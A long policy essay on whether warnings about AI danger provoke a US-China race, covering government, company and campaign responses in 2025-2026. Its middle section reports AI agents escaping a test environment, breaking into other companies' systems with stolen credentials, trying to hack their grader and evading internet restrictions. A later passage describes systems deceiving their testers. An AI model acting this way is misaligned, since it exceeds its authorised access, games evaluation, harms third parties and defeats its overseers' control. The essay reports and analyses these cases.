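A few experts think speed could make the rivalry safer. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when governments can only guess what their rivals have, and that a faster and more open race would shorten it. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, replies in the same volume that rivalry already makes companies cut corners, and that the consequences will get worse as AI improves. Kreps's argument also depends on the race being open, and governments that are racing usually have more to hide.

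The talk of dominance has already made things harder for people in China who share the campaigners' worries. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its Action Plan. A Chinese participant said the plan's opening line about global dominance made it very hard to argue for safety guardrails in China. Several senior officials in the administration that published the plan rejected the idea that AGI was near.

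## How Washington and Beijing answered the warnings of September 2026

September 2026 offers a better test of the backfire argument than the founding of OpenAI or the drafting of the chip controls, since nobody can know what would have happened in those cases without the warnings. Within a few days, some of the best-known people in AI said that the field was moving dangerously fast, and leaders in Washington and Beijing responded almost at once. The test is still imperfect because politicians were reacting to events as well as to warnings. That summer, AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had broken into outside companies' computers.

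### From the break-ins to the essay

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes how two of the models escaped from a closed test environment through a previously unknown flaw. They reached the internet and used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and code. They were apparently trying to get a better score on the test. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI realised its models were responsible.

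According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI disclosed this on 21 July, and the agents hacked a second company, Modal Labs. Altman called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and said it forced OpenAI to pause training its models. He later said on a podcast that developers might have to pace AI so that society had time to prepare for its new abilities.

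On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind. The signatories were worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than anyone can understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing AI development, but did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted to be able to pause later but didn't want a pause now. OpenAI itself endorsed the idea in a statement reprinted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

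IFP, a Washington think tank, finds three claims in the letter: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would pose serious risks, and that building the option to slow down is a good way to deal with them. An official who accepted only the first claim would learn that American companies were about to make a huge advance, and might well want to protect it from China. The letter could therefore have backfired in the way Karnofsky feared.

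In early August the government introduced a voluntary security review for advanced models before their release, according to Axadle's *US Politicians Back AI Development Despite Industry Warnings*. But the letter may have had little influence on the review, because the administration had been restricting models since June. That month it blocked foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on national security grounds, and Anthropic cut off all its customers for several weeks. OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers, because officials found it had similar capabilities.

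These officials clearly believed the models were powerful, and they responded by restricting who could use them. The restrictions didn't stop the companies from training better models, but they delayed releases and lost the companies customers. People who argue that warnings backfire tend to overlook the possibility that a government will want to restrict a technology it considers a weapon, even if it also wants more of it.

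The September warnings began with Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic. He announced that he was leaving the industry and said the people building AI sincerely think it could kill everyone before the decade ends. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, agreed with him on 9 September and put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years above 10 per cent. Coxon had also warned of AI's power, predicting systems that could "hack anything" and revolutionise any field overnight.

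Three days later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. He was also alarmed by how OpenAI's agents had behaved in July. They had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and tried to hack the system that was grading them. He proposed three steps:

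1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of continuing access that employees have, so that they can check how it trains its models and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of AI progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

The heads of rival companies quickly supported Amodei, but they did not all mean the same thing. Yeni Safak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* reports that Altman promised to admit evaluators on the same terms, and that Hassabis thought the essay pointed towards the right path but its details needed work. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he added that research itself was unlikely to slow,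 though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. If the danger comes from systems escaping during training and testing, as they did in July, withholding them from the public won't remove it.

### Washington's answer

House Speaker Mike Johnson responded the next day that if Congress rushed into an emergency session to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead* (Phifer, 2026) quotes him as saying that Congress had to resist imposing "some sort of emergency moratorium". But he accepted that AI needed guardrails and proposed bringing AI executives before Congress to discuss them.

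President Trump called the critics "negative forces" that Sunday and went much further on Monday. Republic World's *'WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!'* prints most of the post containing the slogan. In the post, Trump wrote that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and that only China was happy about it. He said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, mocked Amodei for pretending to be a "perfect little angel", and warned "Traitors, and Leakers" to beware. In another post, quoted in The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*, he called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity a "HOAX". He also predicted that AI and data centres would do more for economic development than oil, gold or the internet.

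Of everyone on the public record, Trump comes closest to the official in the second premise, who accepts the power claim but not the danger claim. But the power he described was economic, and he didn't need a warning about superintelligence to believe in it. His financial disclosures show he has spent millions of dollars on shares in companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle. He had also heard the danger claim and decided that the people making it were dishonest. Karnofsky recommends explaining the danger more clearly, but that does little to persuade a listener who distrusts the speaker.

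Vice President JD Vance expressed a milder version of this distrust. He said the administration wanted to regulate "smartly" and think about the risks. But he found it suspicious that so many AI companies were "begging the government to regulate them", and compared this to a Trojan horse, according to Yeni Safak's *Trump claims 'sick conspiracy' on AI benefits China, touts US regulatory power*. Earlier in the year, Grace had compared AI itself to a Trojan horse.

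Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said that if there were going to be killer robots, he would "rather they be American killer robots than Chinese killer robots". He saw the danger in the warnings but thought it would be worse if China had the robots. But his joke depends on American killer robots obeying Americans, which Coxon and Amodei doubted.

#### Had they said it before?

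Cruz, Johnson and Trump had all invoked the race with China before September. Months before Coxon or Amodei spoke out that month, Cruz asked Musk on his podcast how likely machines were to take over the world. Musk put the chance at 10 to 20 per cent within ten years, and GovTech reports that Cruz replied with the same joke about preferring American killer robots. In June 2026 Cruz was arguing that the winner's values would "suffuse AI", according to Townhall's *Ted Cruz* (2026). His worry about Chinese surveillance and propaganda doesn't depend on AI becoming superintelligent.

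Johnson had called for speed more openly in the spring than in September. In a speech to a forum of lawmakers and investors, reported in Fox News' *Johnson says US will win AI race*, he said that America would win if government resisted "the siren song of control" and that Congress had a duty to "move at the speed that victory demands". Trump had already announced a race for global dominance in his AI Action Plan in July 2025.

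The September warnings therefore did not give these politicians the idea of beating China, but Amodei had helped to keep it in public discussion. In July, at about the time he signed the employees' letter, he warned that authoritarian governments might build more powerful models than the United States. In his September essay, in a passage that Bauschard quotes, he agreed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the grave danger of a Chinese lead. When Johnson answered Amodei by talking about China, he was repeating something Amodei had written, so the episode is a poor test of warnings that leave China out.

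The tone did become harsher. On 28 September Johnson called opposition to new data centres a "Chinese psyop", according to Attack of the Fanboy's *What Do Americans Think About AI Data Centers?*. There was a little evidence of foreign involvement. In August the social network X said it had found a suspected Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts, and roughly 200 of them had posted material that could influence the American debate about AI and energy. That is 0.1 per cent of the accounts, and it doesn't show that China manipulated the many Americans who object to data centres. But when leaders describe caution as a Chinese plot, members of their own party may find it harder to support limits on AI. If the warnings provoked this rhetoric, they did real harm, though by making a slowdown less likely rather than by speeding up development.

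### Beijing's answer

China's Foreign Ministry also responded on Monday 14 September. CBS News quotes it as saying that "narratives of threat" serve only to disrupt global governance of AI. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, quotes the ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, criticising "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". These are probably two translations of the same remark.

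Guo was responding to Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would endanger the United States, though out of context his remark can sound like the Chinese government dismissing the warning that AI might escape control. According to some reports, he was rejecting Trump's view of the race, but Republic World says he spoke before Trump posted that day. President Xi Jinping had warned in June about a "loss of control" of AI, and in July he said countries must work together to keep it under human control.

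The Chinese government publicly accepted the claim that AI is dangerous, but it objected to the American plan to stay ahead and rejected calls for a slower pace. A Fudan University scholar told the Global Times that Washington's concern with containing China risked pushing safety aside. In the same article, an industry analyst insisted that the United States would not constrain China's progress. The Global Times is a government newspaper, so these interviews are better evidence of what Beijing wanted people to hear than of what Chinese experts think in private.

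Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, suggested that Chinese companies may need to speed up to feel the risks. Of the Chinese remarks, this one fits the backfire argument best. If he meant it seriously, American executives who called their own systems dangerous had mainly reminded him how far ahead they were. His reasoning also resembles Amodei's argument against slowing down in 2023. But Huawei sells AI chips, so it has an interest in faster Chinese development, and one executive's remark is not a government decision.

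China also produced version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. The first version came out in September 2024 and the second a year later, so a third would probably have followed regardless of what Amodei wrote.

The US-China dialogue on AI also had earlier origins. After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, the Chinese government said the two had agreed to talks on AI, but the White House did not confirm this. The United States did not announce an AI dialogue until 25 September, during Xi's visit to Washington, Reuters and Axios reported. Trump had called the danger a hoax less than two weeks earlier. The incidents and warnings between May and September may have made him more willing to agree, or the two governments may just have needed something to announce at a summit.

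IFP wants the two governments to use the dialogue to write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI's abilities, and to prepare ways of checking compliance. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI suggested to CBS News that the two countries discuss more modest subjects, such as sharing good practice in cybersecurity and keeping AI away from terrorists. Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thinks each country could reduce the risks for its own security, regardless of what the other does. His approach needs the least trust, but it would not stop either country from rushing when it thinks the other is about to win.

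### What companies and governments did

OpenAI slowed down more than once. After the pause Altman described in July, it announced in August that it had suspended some training of its latest models for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September OpenAI stopped any training in which its most capable models could use outside tools. The Press Trust of India reported that this followed a 20 September incident in which an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. A few days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

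These measures affected training runs and releases directly, unlike anything Trump or Johnson said. But the July and August pauses came before Amodei's essay, the September pause followed a new incident, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved. The essay led to a smaller measure, a promise by Anthropic and OpenAI to let outside evaluators in. This could matter a good deal later, because companies are more likely to keep to a slower pace if someone can check that their competitors are doing the same.

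The government's main response came on 29 September, when Trump and six technology companies signed an accord at the White House. It covered internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press. The auditor resembles Amodei's first step, but may see much less than an evaluator with an employee's access. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Johnson had said that morning that he hoped the guardrails would be voluntary. He thought the companies could "see the handwriting on the wall" and wanted to reassure investors, consumers and the public, as quoted in Political Wire's *Mike Johnson Hopes AI Guardrails Are ‘Voluntary’* (2026).

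A government that a warning had convinced to build superintelligence as fast as possible would not behave this way. But the accord may not slow anyone down, and it gives Congress an excuse to do nothing. By November Amodei was asking for legislation with speed limits, which suggests he didn't think voluntary promises were enough.

Binding rules came mostly from the states. California, New York and Illinois had passed laws on AI oversight, transparency and accountability, according to Ted Lieu's office. In Congress, a Republican and a Democrat had introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require the largest developers to assess their models and report incidents that might lead to a catastrophe. Lieu, a Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with a Texas Republican, citing incidents in which he said AI models were escaping their cages. These laws and bills all predate the September warnings.

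None of the September responses included new public money for faster AI development. The $500 billion Stargate venture, which Trump promoted and private companies backed, dates from the first days of his second term.

### Warnings or incidents?

If Coxon had resigned quietly and Amodei had not published his essay, OpenAI would still have paused training in July and August, and probably again in September. Johnson and Cruz would still have opposed strict rules, because they already did. Trump might not have called AI risk a hoax that week, but he would still have wanted American dominance. The warnings themselves probably led only to the promises about evaluators, a somewhat better chance of an accord, and angrier language from Republican leaders. On balance they seem to have pushed very slightly towards caution, though the accord may achieve nothing.

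The incidents had a larger effect, perhaps because a company can't easily dismiss an attack by its own agents as something campaigners imagined. They could also have encouraged a race, because they demonstrated that agents could break into a well-defended company, a capability military hackers would like to have. In public, at least, the companies treated the incidents as failures of control.

Warnings from earlier years, rather than Amodei's essay, may explain part of the caution that followed the incidents. People had been telling AI companies for more than a decade that their systems might escape, and many of the employees who signed the July letter had joined an industry where that fear was familiar. A company that had never heard of loss of control might have repaired the test environment and continued training the next day.

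A few months is also too short to rule out a backfire. Roosevelt approved full production of the atomic bomb nearly three years after Einstein's letter, and Congress and the Pentagon plan their spending well in advance. An official who read in September that AI might soon take over the entire internet could still put money for an AI weapon of that kind into a later budget. If the administration pressed OpenAI to end its pause, that would be an earlier sign, and much better evidence of acceleration than a post on Truth Social.

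## What people who believe the warnings should say

Suppose the backfire argument is at least partly right, and some warnings make some officials want to speed up AI development. Someone who thinks AI is both powerful and dangerous still has to decide what to say, and to whom. They have at least six options, each meant to make a different step of the argument fail or to reduce the harm if the argument holds.

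### Say little

Staying silent addresses the first premise, because officials can't learn of AI's power from warnings that nobody gives. Silence makes the most sense when few people have noticed an idea, because drawing attention to it is then a hazard in itself. Karnofsky considered and rejected a partial version, in which worried people would talk only to friends and to listeners they trusted to take in the details.

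That might have been good advice in 2010, but the companies now advertise AI's power themselves. In a chapter on the mythology of AGI, the AI Now Institute describes the claim that AGI is just around the corner as central to how they attract investment. Officials will hear that claim even if they never meet a safety campaigner.

If campaigners keep quiet, politicians will hear about AI mostly from the industry and its supporters. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (lgonza, 2026), an assessment of a campaign group, counts at least 530 meetings about AI between British ministers and the industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025. At the department responsible for technology, industry voices outnumbered all others by almost nine to one. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2026) cites a count of 299 US federal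 lobbyists working for Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon in 2024.

People who believe the warnings but stay silent are also withholding something they think is true and important from people whose lives may depend on it. Silence is easier to defend when it covers specific details, such as a military use of AI that a general may not have thought of.

### Talk about present harms instead

AI Now thinks that people who fear AGI and people who sell it both make flawed systems look all-powerful. It also thinks that talk of existential risk encourages the idea that the United States must keep dangerous tools from China. It calls this a "Streisand effect", after the singer whose attempt to suppress a photograph of her house made the photograph famous.

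The chapter implies that campaigners could instead talk about what AI does to people now and listen to those it affects, such as nurses whose hospitals adopt it or parents who object to facial recognition in classrooms. Like silence, this avoids telling officials how powerful AI could become, but it still gives campaigners plenty to say. A defence ministry won't start a crash programme because a rival country has a biased hiring tool. Governments would also have less excuse to neglect current problems while they wait for AGI.

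AI Now cites the Strategic Computing Initiative as an example of what grand claims can do. The Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on it in the 1980s, hoping for new military capabilities and fearing that Japan would dominate AI. The initiative failed even by its own standards. This supports AI Now's view that exaggeration wastes public money, but it also shows that a government can join an AI race without a campaign about superintelligence to alarm it.

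AI Now has weaker evidence that the warnings themselves sped up the industry. It cites an interview with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, who left Google in 2023 to speak about the risks. Hinton did speed up the field, but through research he did long before he began warning about AI.

Whether to drop the power claim depends mostly on whether it is true. AI Now relied on a survey from early 2025 in which 76 per cent of nearly 500 AI researchers thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Since then, OpenAI's agents have broken into another company's systems, and AI has begun to do much of the work of building its successors. This makes the power claim harder to dismiss as a myth, though it doesn't prove superintelligence is close. Rules about present harms, such as those from hiring tools, would not stop a powerful system from escaping. Someone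 who believes the warnings can campaign on both problems, since Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms.

### Explain how AI could harm its builders

Karnofsky's advice addresses the second premise, that officials accept the power claim more readily than the danger claim. He wants listeners to understand the danger well enough to defend a reasonable view in a detailed conversation, rather than just agree that AI safety matters. His main message is that AI could turn on the people who build it, so building it first would not protect them. He also wants people to explain how a system could come to have dangerous aims, because otherwise the worry sounds like science fiction.

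He also wants people to understand that AI systems might deceive those who test them. If a company trains a system until its alarming behaviour stops, the system may have become safe, or it may have learned to misbehave only when nobody can catch it. Karnofsky compares this to the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who seemed unusually clean because he hid his doping so well. Tests can mislead even without deception, because a system may behave differently once it has power, just as King Lear could not find out how his daughters would treat him in power until he had given it to them. People who understand this will be slower to treat a good test result as permission to develop AI at full speed.

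Another message is that developers should have to show that a system is safe before they deploy it. This discourages haste because a system can't be released while its safety is in doubt. However, the July break-in happened during testing, so a rule about deployment would have applied too late to prevent it.

Karnofsky adds that AI companies may need to behave in ways unusual for a business. A company that thinks commercial success and the good of humanity are roughly the same goal will rarely find a reason to wait. He also wants people to feel how unprepared the world is. He thinks the news that this could be the most important century should make people feel slightly sick, rather than eager to go for it, as they naturally would be if told "this could be a billion-dollar company". He is unsure how to convey this, and suggests describing a world transformed by AI in realistic detail. That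 seems risky, because some readers will find such a world exciting.

His remaining message, that research on AI alignment is good for society and deserves prestige, probably does the least to discourage haste. It may draw talented people away from making AI more powerful. But many of the people it attracts will join AI companies, as earlier recruits did, and hiring them may not slow those companies down.

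#### What happened when campaigners briefed lawmakers

In Britain, ControlAI, which wants to prohibit superintelligence, has tried something close to Karnofsky's approach. Leticia García Martínez and her colleagues had no contacts in Parliament when they began briefing lawmakers in late 2024. They asked each one to support a public statement that cites the 2023 warning about extinction, says superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. Several MPs and staff members told them nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction".

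*What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) reports that ControlAI had met more than 70 lawmakers by mid-May 2025, and that about one in three had signed in support of its campaign. A year later the campaign had 125 supporters, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, or about 9 per cent of all lawmakers in those bodies. lgonza reports that 48.5 per cent of politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting.

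These are good results for about three full-time staff. ControlAI won over about 94 parliamentarians a year, compared with about 45 for Zero Hour, a small climate group that also asks parliamentarians to back a specific position but relies on pressure from their constituents. But this comparison comes from two people who disclose that their group works with ControlAI, and other comparisons are less favourable. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on EU membership, signed up 87 MPs in about a year. ControlAI had roughly half as many MPs after 16 months, although its cause was much less familiar and it had no wealthy donor as its chair.

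The briefings count against the second premise, because so many lawmakers publicly accepted a claim about extinction. Many of the people García Martínez met in the first months found AI's power hard to believe. She estimates that 80 to 85 per cent were only somewhat familiar with AI. One staff member told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" For people like this, the power claim may be the main obstacle, although Karnofsky assumed that listeners would find it easier to grasp than the danger claim.

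However, these listeners were unlikely to start a race. Britain has little prospect of beating the United States and China to superintelligence, so "we must build it first" has less appeal there. The lawmakers had also agreed to a meeting, and most have no say over a defence budget. And the statement mentions extinction without explaining how AI could escape its builders' control. A supporter who remembered only the statement would be left with the kind of unexplained warning that worries Karnofsky.

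Results from Congress would be more informative. ControlAI briefed 18 members of Congress, and staff in more than 90 offices, in about nine months with little more than one full-time person. lgonza gives no number of American supporters.

One British lawmaker interrupted a briefing to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" García Martínez now suggests practical steps earlier in the conversation. This is probably the right approach, because a frightened official who is offered no other policy may settle for trying to win the race.

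Lawmakers in Britain and the United States have proposed restrictions on AI, but none of the following measures has slowed its development yet. ControlAI drafted an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced as a private member's bill. Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* points out that such bills very rarely become law. In March 2026 Sobel and other MPs proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. The Commons had not considered it by early May. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders announced legislation on 3 September to ban superintelligence permanently and renewed his call for a pause on advanced AI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes him as the first prominent American politician to propose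 an outright ban.

### Speak to both capitals

If a government understands the danger but expects its rival to race anyway, better explanations won't stop it from racing. People who believe the warnings should instead warn Washington and Beijing together, and offer each a way to check that the other is holding back. This addresses the version of the third premise in which officials understand the whole warning and still conclude that they must lead.

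Sanders tried the first half of this at the US Capitol on 29 April 2026, with a panel of Max Tegmark of MIT, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, and two Chinese academics, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi. The two Chinese academics joined online, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026).

Zeng told the audience that nobody has scientific evidence or a practical method for keeping superintelligence safe. Xue said international efforts had been fragmented, partly because the risks are uncertain and technology changes faster than rules do. He also blamed geopolitical rivalry and called the story of a race between the United States and China inaccurate. He wanted the two countries to develop safety standards together. Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* quotes his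 reason: "if one country is not safe, all of us are not safe".

This could correct an American's assumption that nobody in China worries about losing control of AI. Xue's institute at Tsinghua University, the Institute for AI International Governance, also publicised the event in *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026). A leading Chinese university would be unlikely to advertise a warning that the government found unacceptable.

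Critics began attacking Sanders's meeting of US and Chinese scientists before anyone had spoken. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Sanders of "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI", according to Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*. Bessent thought the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. Fox News (2026) described the Chinese guests as officials linked to China's science ministry who support its preferred model of AI governance. A Washington Post editorial called Sanders's idea of cooperation a dangerous fantasy. Sanders replied that if Trump could sit down with Xi, American and Chinese scientists could sit down together too, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026).

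Bessent's objection is about who writes the rules and doesn't address the warning. An American standard would protect Americans from an escaped Chinese system only if China followed the standard, which would require talking to China. The critics could have made a better case by asking how anyone would enforce an agreement. Neither professor could commit the Chinese government to anything, and neither proposed a way to check whether it was keeping a promise. Zeng himself said that consensus was no longer enough and people now needed concrete measures.

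In *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, issued by his office on 11 May, Senator Bernie Sanders asked Trump and Xi to let scientists share technical information and agree on "AI redlines" for dangerous behaviour. These measures would be much more useful with inspections of the largest data centres, or with chips that could report what their owners were training. Proposing such checks would also give campaigners an answer to the objection that China will cheat.

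The panel itself probably changed little because, as Sanders said at the event, AI was apparently already on the agenda for the May summit. Sharing a platform with Chinese academics is also a political liability when American leaders are inclined to call caution a Chinese plot. Campaigners might do better to have scientists speak mainly to their own governments, with the same message in both countries. For a private briefing of senators from both parties on 16 September, Sanders chose Hinton, Tegmark and the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (2026).

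### Use the language of national security

Officials have limited time, but they make time for threats to national security. Campaigners who call superintelligence a security threat hope that the resulting restrictions will outweigh any speed-up in AI development, which would make the fifth premise false. ControlAI already takes this approach, and its *2025 Impact report* describes its British supporters as lawmakers "recognizing superintelligence as a national security threat". RUSI, a British defence research institute, has published a commentary saying that the common-sense response is to prevent superintelligence altogether.

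The US government's restrictions on Anthropic's models in June 2026 show that security fears can slow companies. But "AI threatens our security" can mean that any superintelligence would endanger us, or that a Chinese one would. A British lawmaker might hear the first meaning and support regulation, while an American official might hear the second and support a race. That would strengthen the third premise in Washington, where it matters most. AI Now thinks fears of existential risk have already contributed to increasingly aggressive export controls.

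A government that treats AI as a security threat may come to see every advance in AI as a threat, and provoke its rival into doing the same. In January 2025 many Americans reacted with alarm to DeepSeek's R1 model because a Chinese company had made it. They paid less attention to the fact that anyone could download it. At about the same time, OpenAI rated the risk of o3-mini acting autonomously as "medium", a first for its models, but this got much less coverage. People who feared losing control of AI had more reason to worry about o3-mini's rating, but the language of national security drew attention to R1.

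Campaigners could reduce this problem by naming particular activities as threats, such as giving AI control of nuclear weapons or releasing a dangerous model for anyone to copy. What governments consider acceptable can change. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald describes how American leaders considered using nuclear weapons in Korea in 1953 but had no such plans in the Gulf War of 1991, and attributes much of the difference to a taboo that developed in between. A taboo against some uses of AI would restrain the United States as well as its rivals, without requiring any country to be ahead.

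People who use security language should also avoid exaggerating what AI can do for an army. Countries fight most wars for limited aims, and better technology often doesn't decide them. The American economy is more than a thousand times the size of Afghanistan's, yet the United States withdrew in 2021 and the Taliban returned to power. A campaigner can say this and still warn that AI is dangerous, because a system could escape its builders' control without first giving them a decisive advantage in war.

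### Improve institutions

Landau-Taylor would stop trying to influence when powerful AI arrives. He argues that nobody knows the date, and that a delay could push its arrival into a period when governments are less competent. He recommends improving institutions generally, so that officials understand the fields they regulate, universities get rid of fraud, and engineers who know their own production processes run technology companies. This work would be useful even if superintelligence never came.

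It doesn't aim to stop warnings from causing a race, but it might weaken the second premise anyway, since officials who understood AI would find the danger claim easier to follow. Their understanding could certainly improve. In 2025, a campaigner whom García Martínez quotes met a congressional district office director who needed materials explaining what a data centre is. Most British MPs have only three to five staff, and many of those spend their time on constituents' problems. Briefing such people about AI is a modest way to improve an institution.

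But a competent government can also race more effectively. Landau-Taylor thinks Eisenhower's administration would have handled a world-changing technology better than Obama's. Under Eisenhower, the American nuclear arsenal grew from over a thousand warheads to around twenty thousand.

Reform is also slow. Landau-Taylor describes brief periods of renewal followed by long decay. If superintelligence arrives within a few years, universities and government departments are unlikely to improve much before then. His advice best suits someone who thinks superintelligence is decades away. People who expect it sooner have a reason to want a delay as well as better institutions, because a delay would give reformers time to work.
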